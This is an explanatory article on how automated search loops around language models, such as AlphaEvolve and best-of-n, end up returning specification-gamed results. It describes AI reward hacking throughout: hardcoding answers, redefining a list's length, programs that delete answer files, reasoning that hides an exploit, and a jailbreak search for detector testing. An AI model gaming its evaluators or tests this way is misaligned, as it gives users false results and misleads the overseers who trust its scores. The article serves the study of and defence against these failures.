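# How search loops around aligned language models bring back specification gaming

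## What an outer loop is and why a well-behaved model inside it may not be enough

An outer loop is an automated search built around a large language model. The model, called the proposer, writes a candidate, usually a program. A second program, the evaluator, runs the candidate and scores it. The loop favours high-scoring candidates, and in most designs it repeatedly prompts the model to improve on them. Researchers use such loops to look for faster algorithms and new mathematical constructions, often successfully.

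They also run into a puzzling failure. Someone who reads the individual exchanges with the model may find only plausible attempts to improve some code, and yet the program that the system finally returns has a high score and does not do what its users wanted. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind. They call the problem a frequent one, though they give no rate for it. In one case the system had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. (An evaluator that counts items by taking the length of a list would then get whatever number the candidate supplied.)

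The general name for this is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Many papers call it reward hacking. Neither term implies intent, which matters here because a loop can produce this result even when no person or model intended it.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (often a naive one) and an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers for any candidate. The system can rewrite the parts of the program that the user has marked as open to change, but it cannot edit the evaluation function. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a small example in which the program proposes the centres of some circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed output, computes a radius and returns it as the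 score. Only the evaluator contains the geometry, so the mathematician has to make sure that its score reflects the intended mathematics.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the cycle in six lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with a few other programs as "inspirations".
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
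3. Ask a language model for a change, which it writes as a set of edits: this exact piece of code out, that piece in.
4. Apply the edits to the parent to get a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child and its results in the database.

The cycle then repeats, with many copies running at once. The database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many niches, and from "island" models, in which several subpopulations evolve separately. Both help prevent one early success from crowding out every other idea. In the prompt, earlier programs appear with their scores under a line describing them as having "performed well on the task at hand". They did score well, but whether they did the task well depends on how accurately the evaluator measures it.

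None of these steps changes the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely at inference time, after the model's training is over. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model can learn to cheat because training rewards it for cheating. AlphaEvolve's model is the same at the last call as at the first, and only the prompts and the stock of earlier programs have changed.

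### FunSearch, its successors and plain best-of-n

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch paired a frozen code model with an evaluator and evolved a single short function inside a fixed skeleton. Each prompt held two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score and numbered v0 and v1, followed by the header of a v2 for the model to complete. The system periodically emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted them with copies of the best programs from the others. The published results took about a million samples and included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any known before. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of code, uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

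Several open systems follow the same recipe. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) adds Evolution of Heuristics, ReEvo and LLaMEA, and notes that by default such systems get each candidate from a single request to a model that has no tools for running code. Newer designs give the model more freedom. In AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026), a coding agent chooses which past candidates to read and runs its own experiments before it submits anything. A few systems also train the model during the search, so the proposer changes as the search runs.

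The simplest outer loop is best-of-n, which involves no evolution. The system sends the same prompt n times, scores the n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Like AlphaEvolve, it selects by score alone, and drawing more samples gives a rare flaw more chances to appear in the winning answer. But no candidate influences any other, so each of the n samples has the same probability *p* of containing a given exploit. In an evolutionary loop, *p* can change during the run because what the model sees on each call depends on which earlier candidates scored well.

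### The proxy score and the intended objective

The intended objective *J*(x) measures how well a candidate x does what the people running the search want, and the proxy score *Ĵ*(x) is the score the evaluator gives x. The loop maximises *Ĵ* because the user has no program that computes *J*. When the two share a scale, the proxy gap of a candidate is *Ĵ*(x) − *J*(x).

A gap alone does no harm. An evaluator that added ten points to every candidate would leave the ranking as it was. The trouble comes when the two measures disagree about which of two candidates is better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition for reinforcement learning, and it carries over to programs easily: a proxy is hackable if there are candidates x and x′ such that

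*Ĵ*(x) < *Ĵ*(x′) and yet *J*(x) > *J*(x′).

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. So an incomplete score can be safe, but it takes some luck or care. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the full set of randomised behaviours, two reward functions can avoid reversals only if one of them is constant. Over a finite set, there are always some non-trivial pairs without reversals. A search considers finitely many programs, so the theorem does not imply that every evaluator allows reversals, but it also does not show that any particular evaluator is safe.

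*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), which draws on a long record of such cases in digital evolution, distinguishes reward hacking from side-effects. A side-effect is damage done on the way to the objective, while in reward hacking the search never reaches the objective. An example of reward hacking comes from one of the benchmark tasks that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined. The task was to rearrange the rows of a table so that a language model processing them could reuse as much earlier work as possible. The original evaluator did not check that the output was a rearrangement of the input, so a candidate that discarded the table and returned copies of one long constant row scored 0.994. The best honest rearrangement the researchers found scored 0.737.

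A metric can also diverge from its goal without anything that looks like cheating. On a task of recovering a clean signal from a noisy one, the metric rewards smoothness, and the exact clean signal scores only 0.727. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed the cruder loopholes, all five search systems in their comparison still scored above that, from 0.7286 to 0.7948. Smoothing is an ordinary way to remove noise, and nobody would call a program dishonest for doing it, but above 0.727 a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

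### What "well-behaved" can mean

People who call a language model aligned or well-behaved may have rather different properties in mind, and these protect a search to different degrees.

A low base rate, meaning that an ordinary sample from the model seldom contains an exploit, is the easiest property to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's source code, so that software could detect their use with certainty. Averaged over four types of exploit, the twelve models' rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 28% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the solution in 1.8% and exploited the bug in 36%. Each run was three games in a row, so these are not rates per sample, and planted loopholes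 are presumably easier to find than accidental ones. Still, it seems a mistake to give a model a single base rate, because the rate also depends on the exploit and the setting. In most of the games where Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty, the rate rose with it, which is a problem for outer loops because people mainly use them on hard problems.

Much safety training aims to make models refuse harmful requests, but refusal is rarely relevant in an outer loop. Nearly all the prompts a model receives there contain nothing to refuse, such as a request for a better way to pack circles.

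The most demanding property is that the model tries to do the task as its author meant it. This would help a great deal, but only if the model can work out what the author meant. Bäuerle and colleagues found that users' problem statements often lacked important details, and that the mathematicians worked out what they wanted partly by watching experiments go wrong. Explicit instructions also have limits. When Roth and colleagues forbade hacking in the prompt, all five models they tested hacked less, but the rates did not fall to zero.

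### Three routes to a gamed result

**Knowing exploitation.** The proposer may recognise that it can raise the score without doing the task better, and write for the score. Models also do this outside outer loops. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking during testing. The redefined list looks like a case inside a loop, since code like that is hard to write by accident, but it is difficult to be sure. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which shows in the model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the reasoning gives a plausible but invented account that hides the exploit. Reasoning that shows no sign of an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't intend one.

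**Innocent error.** A candidate may contain an ordinary mistake, or just an odd choice, that happens to raise the score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes using AlphaEvolve to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, as test material for a misuse detector. Some runs drifted towards extremely long prompts, which take no understanding of the metric to write. These prompts crashed the servers, and the metric counted a missing response as a successful jailbreak. The researchers call this unintentional reward hacking, and they reduced it by counting missing responses as failures.

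In the same project, the score also rose because of noise. AlphaEvolve tried roughly 2,500 detector designs, and the researchers believe lucky random seeds produced a large early improvement, since results on test data improved less than the optimised score did.

Even when the model writes good code, that code can find an exploit when it runs. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve search programs, each of which could try up to millions of constructions within a fixed time. They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source of it was evaluators that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a check at separate points. A numerical optimiser that was not written to cheat can still end up with a function that is positive at every point checked and negative in between.

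**Inherited exploits.** Earlier candidates in the prompt may lead the model to write something it would not have written without them. One of Farahbakhsh and colleagues' tasks scored programs on how well they balanced a workload they were not supposed to know in advance. The agent received each candidate's printed output as feedback, and every evaluation replayed the same workloads in the same order. Some candidates printed their inputs. Later candidates hardcoded the answers, which raised the best score from 0.153, reached honestly, to 0.201. Programmers often print inputs when debugging, so that step may have been harmless. Hardcoding the answers looks more like a knowing exploit, but it was only possible because earlier candidates had printed the inputs.

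Other work supports the idea that context can do this without any training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that in-context reinforcement learning can make honest models reward hack. *COBALT* (2026) gave models wrong test cases as feedback on their code and found that even recent models often abandoned correct behaviour to follow it. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Part of this repetition must come from knowledge, since a model that has found the hidden file knows where it is. The distinction between knowing how to hack and being more willing to do so matters less for an outer loop, because a stored candidate passes on the knowledge too.

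AlphaEvolve's database stores each program and its results, but not why the program scores as it does. The loop therefore treats a deliberate trick, a lucky bug and a copied shortcut with equal scores as equally good parents. Users can add a language model's grades for qualities such as simplicity, and can discard candidates that fail such a check, but if a flaw passes every check, the program still benefits from it. Training a model not to cheat knowingly prevents deliberate tricks but does little to prevent lucky bugs or copied shortcuts.

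Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the evaluator as a guard against the model's confabulations, and it does filter out errors that lower the score. This is much of why the method works. Novikov and colleagues matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. But when an error raises the score, the evaluator keeps it and drops competitors whose lower scores are accurate. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one such candidate can dominate the choice of parents, spread through the population and leave the rest of the search practically meaningless.

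## What digital evolution showed before language models

Loops that score candidates, keep the best and vary them are decades older than language models. Researchers in digital evolution hold a population of candidates in a computer (programs, robot bodies, circuit layouts), score each one with a fitness function, copy the high scorers and make random changes to the copies. The fitness function serves as the evaluator, and random mutation produces the variations, as a language model does in AlphaEvolve. Random changes have no motives, good or bad, so motives can't explain why such a search ends in specification gaming.

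### How the anecdotes came together

Digital evolution researchers used to share stories of gamed fitness functions by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes to publish, with their submitters as co-authors.

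"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four groups. In the first, the fitness function did not measure what the researcher had in mind. The second, "unintended debugging", covers bugs in a simulator or in hardware that raised the score. The third contains legitimate solutions that went beyond what anyone expected, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in nature. Only 11 of the 27 titled stories fall into the first two groups, which contain nearly all the specification gaming.

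Many of the other results are good news. For example, Antoine Cully's team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The same process produces exploits, and the only difference is whether the score measures what the researchers care about.

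### What evolved and why it scored

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. For movement on land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs, or perhaps a snake-like wriggle, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling turned their large initial potential energy into speed, which raised their average velocity substantially in such a short trial. Some creatures added a somersault, which kept them moving for longer. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

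Peter Krcah's first fix worked less well. Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical results stood about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. So Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a tower could not raise by standing still. Some of the next creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Krcah discovered this only by watching the creatures, because their scores looked like those of excellent jumpers.

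Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. An organism that performs certain tasks runs faster and so replicates faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, and faster replication interfered with this. So he had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

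Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test but replicated faster than ever outside it. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, which helped but did not stop the climb. Organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

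Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead". If a language model behaved this way, people would probably suspect deception. In these organisms, the behavior required only a mutation that made replication depend on an input, and a filter that deleted the fast mutants without it.

Program repair is closer to what today's loops do. GenProg, an early system for fixing bugs automatically, evolves sequences of edits to a faulty program. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, a page about the system, these edits insert, delete or move code, and a candidate that passes more tests has higher fitness. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program with a bug, the tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so it passed.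 (A language model can arrive at much the same place: *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a do-nothing program that scored because the evaluator never checked the length of its output.)

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with the right answer, which it read from a text file. After several generations, many candidates with perfect scores appeared at once, all of them visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to it and every other candidate. In a third project, which limited how much processor time a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

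In a case from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly and gently. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. It stored the braking force as a number of limited size, and a force too large to store rolled over to zero. A candidate that braked far too hard could therefore register no force and get a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

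### Why selection is enough

None of these searches represented the loophole in advance. GenProg's mutations do not depend on what the tests check, and Sims's did not depend on how the score treated falling. Each search needed only a flaw in the score, a random change that exploited it, and a rule that kept high scorers as parents. So gaming can occur even when whatever writes the candidates has no bad intentions.

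Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended outcome, which would help explain why a search finds the exploit first. A very small change can make a sorting program return nothing, whereas a correct repair has to fix the fault and leave everything else working. In another of their examples, which involved no cheating, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that drive towards a light. A textbook design steers by fine corrections to left and right, but many of the evolved robots got there by spinning, which was a perfectly good solution and in some ways a better one. An extremely large part of the search space leads to spinning, while the textbook design occupies a tiny part because its settings have to balance delicately. It seems right to expect that if there are many ways to cheat and few ways to do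 the job, a blind search will usually find a way to cheat first.

This would also explain why the first repair to a score so often fails, as it did for Krcah and Ofria. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Each patch removes one family of high-scoring wrong answers, and the search then finds whichever remaining one is easiest to reach.

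### How often it happens

Ninety stories cannot give a failure rate when the number of experiments behind them is unknown. People submitted them because they were surprising, and the organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they think its most frequent source is likely a gap between the intended and the actual target of selection. That is the judgement of many experienced people and deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement, and Lehman and colleagues themselves suggest a survey of practitioners as future work. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because papers usually report the final, successful experiment, so a gamed run that someone noticed and fixed goes unreported.

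In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar program repair systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even for the inputs in the test suite, and had passed because of errors in the code that ran the tests. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It generated at least as many correct patches as each of the other three systems.

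So with test suites of the quality used in those benchmarks, the search normally produced a wrong patch, like the empty list. We don't know how far this carries over to creatures, lenses or aircraft brakes, since the rate of wrong results must depend heavily on how well the score measures what the designers want.

### When a language model writes the mutations

Joel Lehman, the first author of the anecdote collection, also led the work that brought language models into this kind of search, *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). In genetic programming, the branch of digital evolution that evolves code, a standard mutation treats the program as a tree and replaces a randomly chosen branch with a randomly generated one. *Evolution through Large Models* keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random mutation with a language model trained on code, including records of the changes programmers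 made to existing files. The model can therefore approximate the changes a person would be likely to make.

Later systems mostly prompt a general-purpose model, as AlphaEvolve does. The tutorial system in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) returns the parent when the model's reply is malformed.

*Evolution through Large Models* compared random mutation with mutation by a language model trained on code changes. The test used 4-Parity, a task in which a program reports whether the number of ones among four bits is even or odd. The researchers put bugs into a working program and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. With five bugs, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 trials, but the model did succeed. Random edits have to fix all five bugs by luck, which gets less likely with each added bug, while a model that has learned what such code normally looks like can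 make several related changes at once.

The advantage is less clear on real software. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up JCodec, an open-source Java project, with random edits and with edits by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the project's unit tests on 1,000 edits of each type, then used each type in a separate local search of 1,000 evaluations.

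| Type of edit | Passed all tests, of 1,000 | Distinct patches among these | Best speed-up in local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: copy, delete, replace or swap statements | 91 | 80 | 508 ms |
| Random: insert a break, continue or return | 166 | 161 | 313 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medium prompt | 292 | 154 | 395 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, detailed prompt | 230 | 110 | 316 ms |

The model's edits passed far more often than random ones, but nearly half of its passing edits under the medium prompt were repeats. Excluding repeats, random insertions did slightly better. Random edits also produced the largest speed-up. With the shortest prompt, none of the model's 1,000 sampled edits could be parsed, so the prompt's wording mattered as much as whether the edits were random or came from the model.

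The model's edits seldom did damage, which is the result most relevant to gaming. In the local search with the medium prompt, 530 of them compiled, and 520 of those passed every test. Of the 213 random statement edits that compiled, only 105 passed. A random operator produces many programs that run but no longer do their job, and GenProg's empty list came from one that happened to pass a weak test. If a model rarely writes such programs, selection has far fewer of them to choose from.

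There is also evidence that the gains can be real. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) uses a language model to evolve formulas that fit data. It compared the model's mutations with random ones on two datasets, with five runs each, and measured the error within and beyond the range of the data used for fitting. The model's mutations produced more accurate formulas. If they had merely exploited quirks of the fitted data, the error beyond that range should have shown it.

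### A narrower search with habits of its own

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to see where model-written mutations lead without it. They started from a small program for an agent in a grid world, asked a model to mutate it, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times. To compare structure, they reduced each program to a skeleton that leaves out details such as which way the agent turns.

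The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in its 300 steps, while random mutation from the same starting programs visited about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between a few versions. Results varied widely across prompts and models. Chains given the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" averaged 1.7 skeletons, while those asked for "exploratory modifications" averaged 140, about as many as random mutation. In one case Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached as many as 225. The model comparison used one chain per model and prompt and a tiny programming language, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

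Selection does not seem to stop the repetition. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyses recorded runs of four evolutionary frameworks on 16 tasks. About 30% of the code lines added during these searches were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

The exploits a search finds therefore probably depend a lot on which model it uses. If the model writes only a narrow range of programs, the search will seldom produce a bizarre one, so it will miss many of the bizarre exploits that random mutation finds. But if an exploit is among the few forms the model produces often, the search will find it repeatedly, and a second run with the same model is likely to find it too.

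### Exploits that sensible code can still reach

Readable code does not have to behave sensibly either. The main experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* evolved hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots out of masses and springs in a two-dimensional simulated world called Sodarace. The interface between the programs and the simulator protected the physics engine from tampering, but some walkers descended from a radial starting design still exploited chaotic dynamics to cross flat ground. The language model wrote ordinary code that described a body, and the exploit appeared only when the simulator set that body in motion, as with Sims's falling towers.

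Siper and Khalifa (2026) point out in *ELMER* that a small change to code can alter nearly every action a program takes, while a larger rewrite may alter none. Someone reading a short, sensible edit therefore learns little about how much it changes the program's behaviour.

Weak tests remain a problem too. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had language models repair real bugs in Python projects and write a test for each bug from its description. The developers' own tests, which the models had not seen, then showed that some patches that passed the model-written test were wrong: 21.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with GPT-4o. Both models are now well behind the best. The model-written tests were partly responsible, but the study did not separate their effect from that of bad patches. The figures aren't directly comparable with those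 of Qi and colleagues, who examined different bugs and tests, but wrong patches are clearly no longer the norm.

Results were worse when Ahmed and colleagues used a loop to revise the patches that had failed. They showed Claude the test and let it revise for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more patches that passed the test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One patch was supposed to make the code display stored data as JSON, a standard text format. The revised version did this for the example in the test, but it showed a blank when data could not be converted, while the developers wanted it to show the data itself. A reader would be unlikely to pick this out as a cheat because it looks like normal defensive programming, and the loop accepted it because it passed the test.

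Random mutation would almost never produce some exploits. GenProg reuses code already in the program, and it could return an empty list just by deleting or moving lines. But a program that stores the expected answers and returns them for familiar inputs needs several new parts that fit together and are useless on their own. So does the list in AlphaEvolve that misreports its own length. An operator that can make five coordinated repairs at once, as in the 4-Parity result, can also make five coordinated changes that fool a test. Language models are also trained on a great deal of test code, so they can predict what a test usually checks. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* considers the risk most acute where agents can inspect and modify the evaluation code.

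It is a fairly safe inference that a model reaches further in this way, but none of the direct comparisons here between random and model-written mutation ran both on the same flawed evaluator and counted the exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using such loops to improve the performance of computer systems, comes closest with an observation that reward hacking became significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. It therefore recommends limited edits and, where a full rewrite is unavoidable, first removing from the program any code that does not need to evolve.

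## Best-of-n: how choosing the top score concentrates rare flaws

A search can return an exploit nearly every time even if its language model rarely writes one, because the search considers many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In best-of-n, no candidate builds on another, so any harm comes from this selection alone, and we can use elementary probability to calculate how large that harm could be.

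### From a rare flaw to a likely result

Let A be some property an output can have, such as containing a particular exploit, and let *p* be the probability that one ordinary sample has it. One sample lacks the property with probability 1 − *p*, and if the samples are independent, all n of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Best-of-n can return an output with property A only if at least one sample has it, so

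P(the returned output has A) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The two sides are equal when every output with A outscores every output without it. An exploit that breaks the evaluator and gets full marks comes close to meeting this condition.

If the exploit always gets the top score and *p* is 0.8%, best-of-10 returns the exploit about 8% of the time, best-of-100 about 55% and best-of-500 about 98%. Someone who read 50 ordinary samples from the same model would have a 67% chance of seeing no exploit.

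The calculation assumes that samples are independent and share the same *p*. Repeatedly sampling an unchanged model with the same prompt meets this condition, but *p* must then be the rate for that prompt. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and using that average in the formula overstates the risk when rates differ between tasks. For example, a model might use an exploit in 80% of its samples on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Its average rate would be 0.8%, for which the formula gives 55%, but best-of-100 would return the exploit on only about 1% of tasks. Measured cheating rates do differ a lot between tasks, so the 55% is better read as a warning about a task where the model sometimes cheats than as a forecast for all tasks.

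### What the divergence bound guarantees

Researchers often describe the effect of best-of-n by how far it shifts the model's outputs from their ordinary distribution. If π(y) is the probability that a single sample is the output y, and πₙ(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns y, then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs that are rare in single samples.

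Several papers gave this divergence as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound:

KL(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound is 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The true divergence can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which is more plausible for long programs than for short edits.

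Since the divergence is finite, best-of-n returns only text that the model could have written in an ordinary sample. Training doesn't guarantee this in practice, because it can make behaviour common that nobody would have seen in the original model. But Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives some positive probability to every possible text. It is therefore more useful to ask how much likelier a rare output can become.

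Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most n, because an output can win only if the model draws it, and the expected number of times it appears among n samples is n times its ordinary probability. If a behaviour occurs once in a million samples, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 uses. This limit no longer keeps such behaviour rare when a search takes a million samples, as FunSearch did.

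The divergence figure is a much weaker guarantee about rare events. A change in distribution with a divergence of 3.6 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 31%. Wahi also uses the divergence to bound how much selection can widen the average gap between proxy score and true reward. If the scoring error always lies within a range of width M, the average gap can change by at most M√(KL/2). Under the best-of-n formula for KL, this bound exceeds M once n reaches 20. From then on it adds no information, because the average gap can't change by more than M anyway.

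### A model with five possible outputs

Wahi considers an imaginary model with only five possible outputs, labelled a to e. Each has a true reward, which stands for the intended objective, and a score from an imperfect evaluator called proxy A. These scores are roughly right for the model's common outputs but far too high for two rare ones, d and e.

The chance that each output wins can be calculated exactly. Put the outputs in order of proxy score, and let F(i) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than output i. All n samples score no higher than i with probability F(i)ⁿ, so output i is the winner with probability F(i)ⁿ − F(i−1)ⁿ. For output c at n = 10, that is 0.96¹⁰ − 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.557. The same calculation for every output gives these results:

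| Output | True reward | Proxy A | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 55.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 0.7% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| **Expected true reward** | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| **Expected proxy score** | | | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

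Selection helps a lot at first. With 10 samples, it almost never returns the worthless output a and usually returns c, the best one. The expected true reward peaks at 0.68 when n is 8. After that, extra samples mostly give d and e more chances to appear. At n = 1,000 the user nearly always gets e, which an ordinary sample produces once in 200 times, and the result is worse than taking a single sample without scoring it. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only that score would think the outputs were steadily improving.

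Output d also shows why the basic formula is an upper bound. Among 1,000 samples, d is practically certain to appear, but e nearly always appears too and scores higher.

Wahi's proxy B instead gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worthless output a, which makes up half of the model's ordinary samples. The expected true reward drops from 0.31 with one sample to 0.18 with two and about 0.001 with ten, so selection does harm from the start. Checking a few ordinary samples should easily reveal this error, but would often miss the overrated output e under proxy A.

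By contrast, an evaluator that added the same constant to every true reward would do no harm, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. With enough samples, best-of-n would always return c.

### Selecting for luck

A score can also be misleading when no output contains an exploit, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck. AlphaEvolve's search for misuse detectors, for instance, seems to have picked some designs partly for their lucky random seeds. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

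The simplest model treats the proxy score as true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a normal distribution, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the real share of a candidate's apparent advantage is, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error have the same standard deviation, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. When both standard deviations are 1 point, the winner of 100 candidates looks about 3.5 points better than average but is about 1.8 points better. A perfect evaluator would have found a candidate 2.5 points better than average. If the error has three times the standard deviation of quality, only a tenth of the apparent advantage is real.

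This kind of noise wastes effort and makes users too optimistic, but it never makes further sampling harmful. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises the winner's real advantage from about 1.8 to 2.3. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments and conclude that something else must also have contributed.

The error may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so we should expect an occasional enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a search that accepts only candidates above some score and keeps raising that threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the expected quality of the accepted candidates falls back to that of an ordinary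 sample. A candidate can reach an enormous score through extraordinary quality or an extraordinary error, and here the error is far more common, so almost none of the winner's apparent advantage is real. If the error has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality instead rises without limit.

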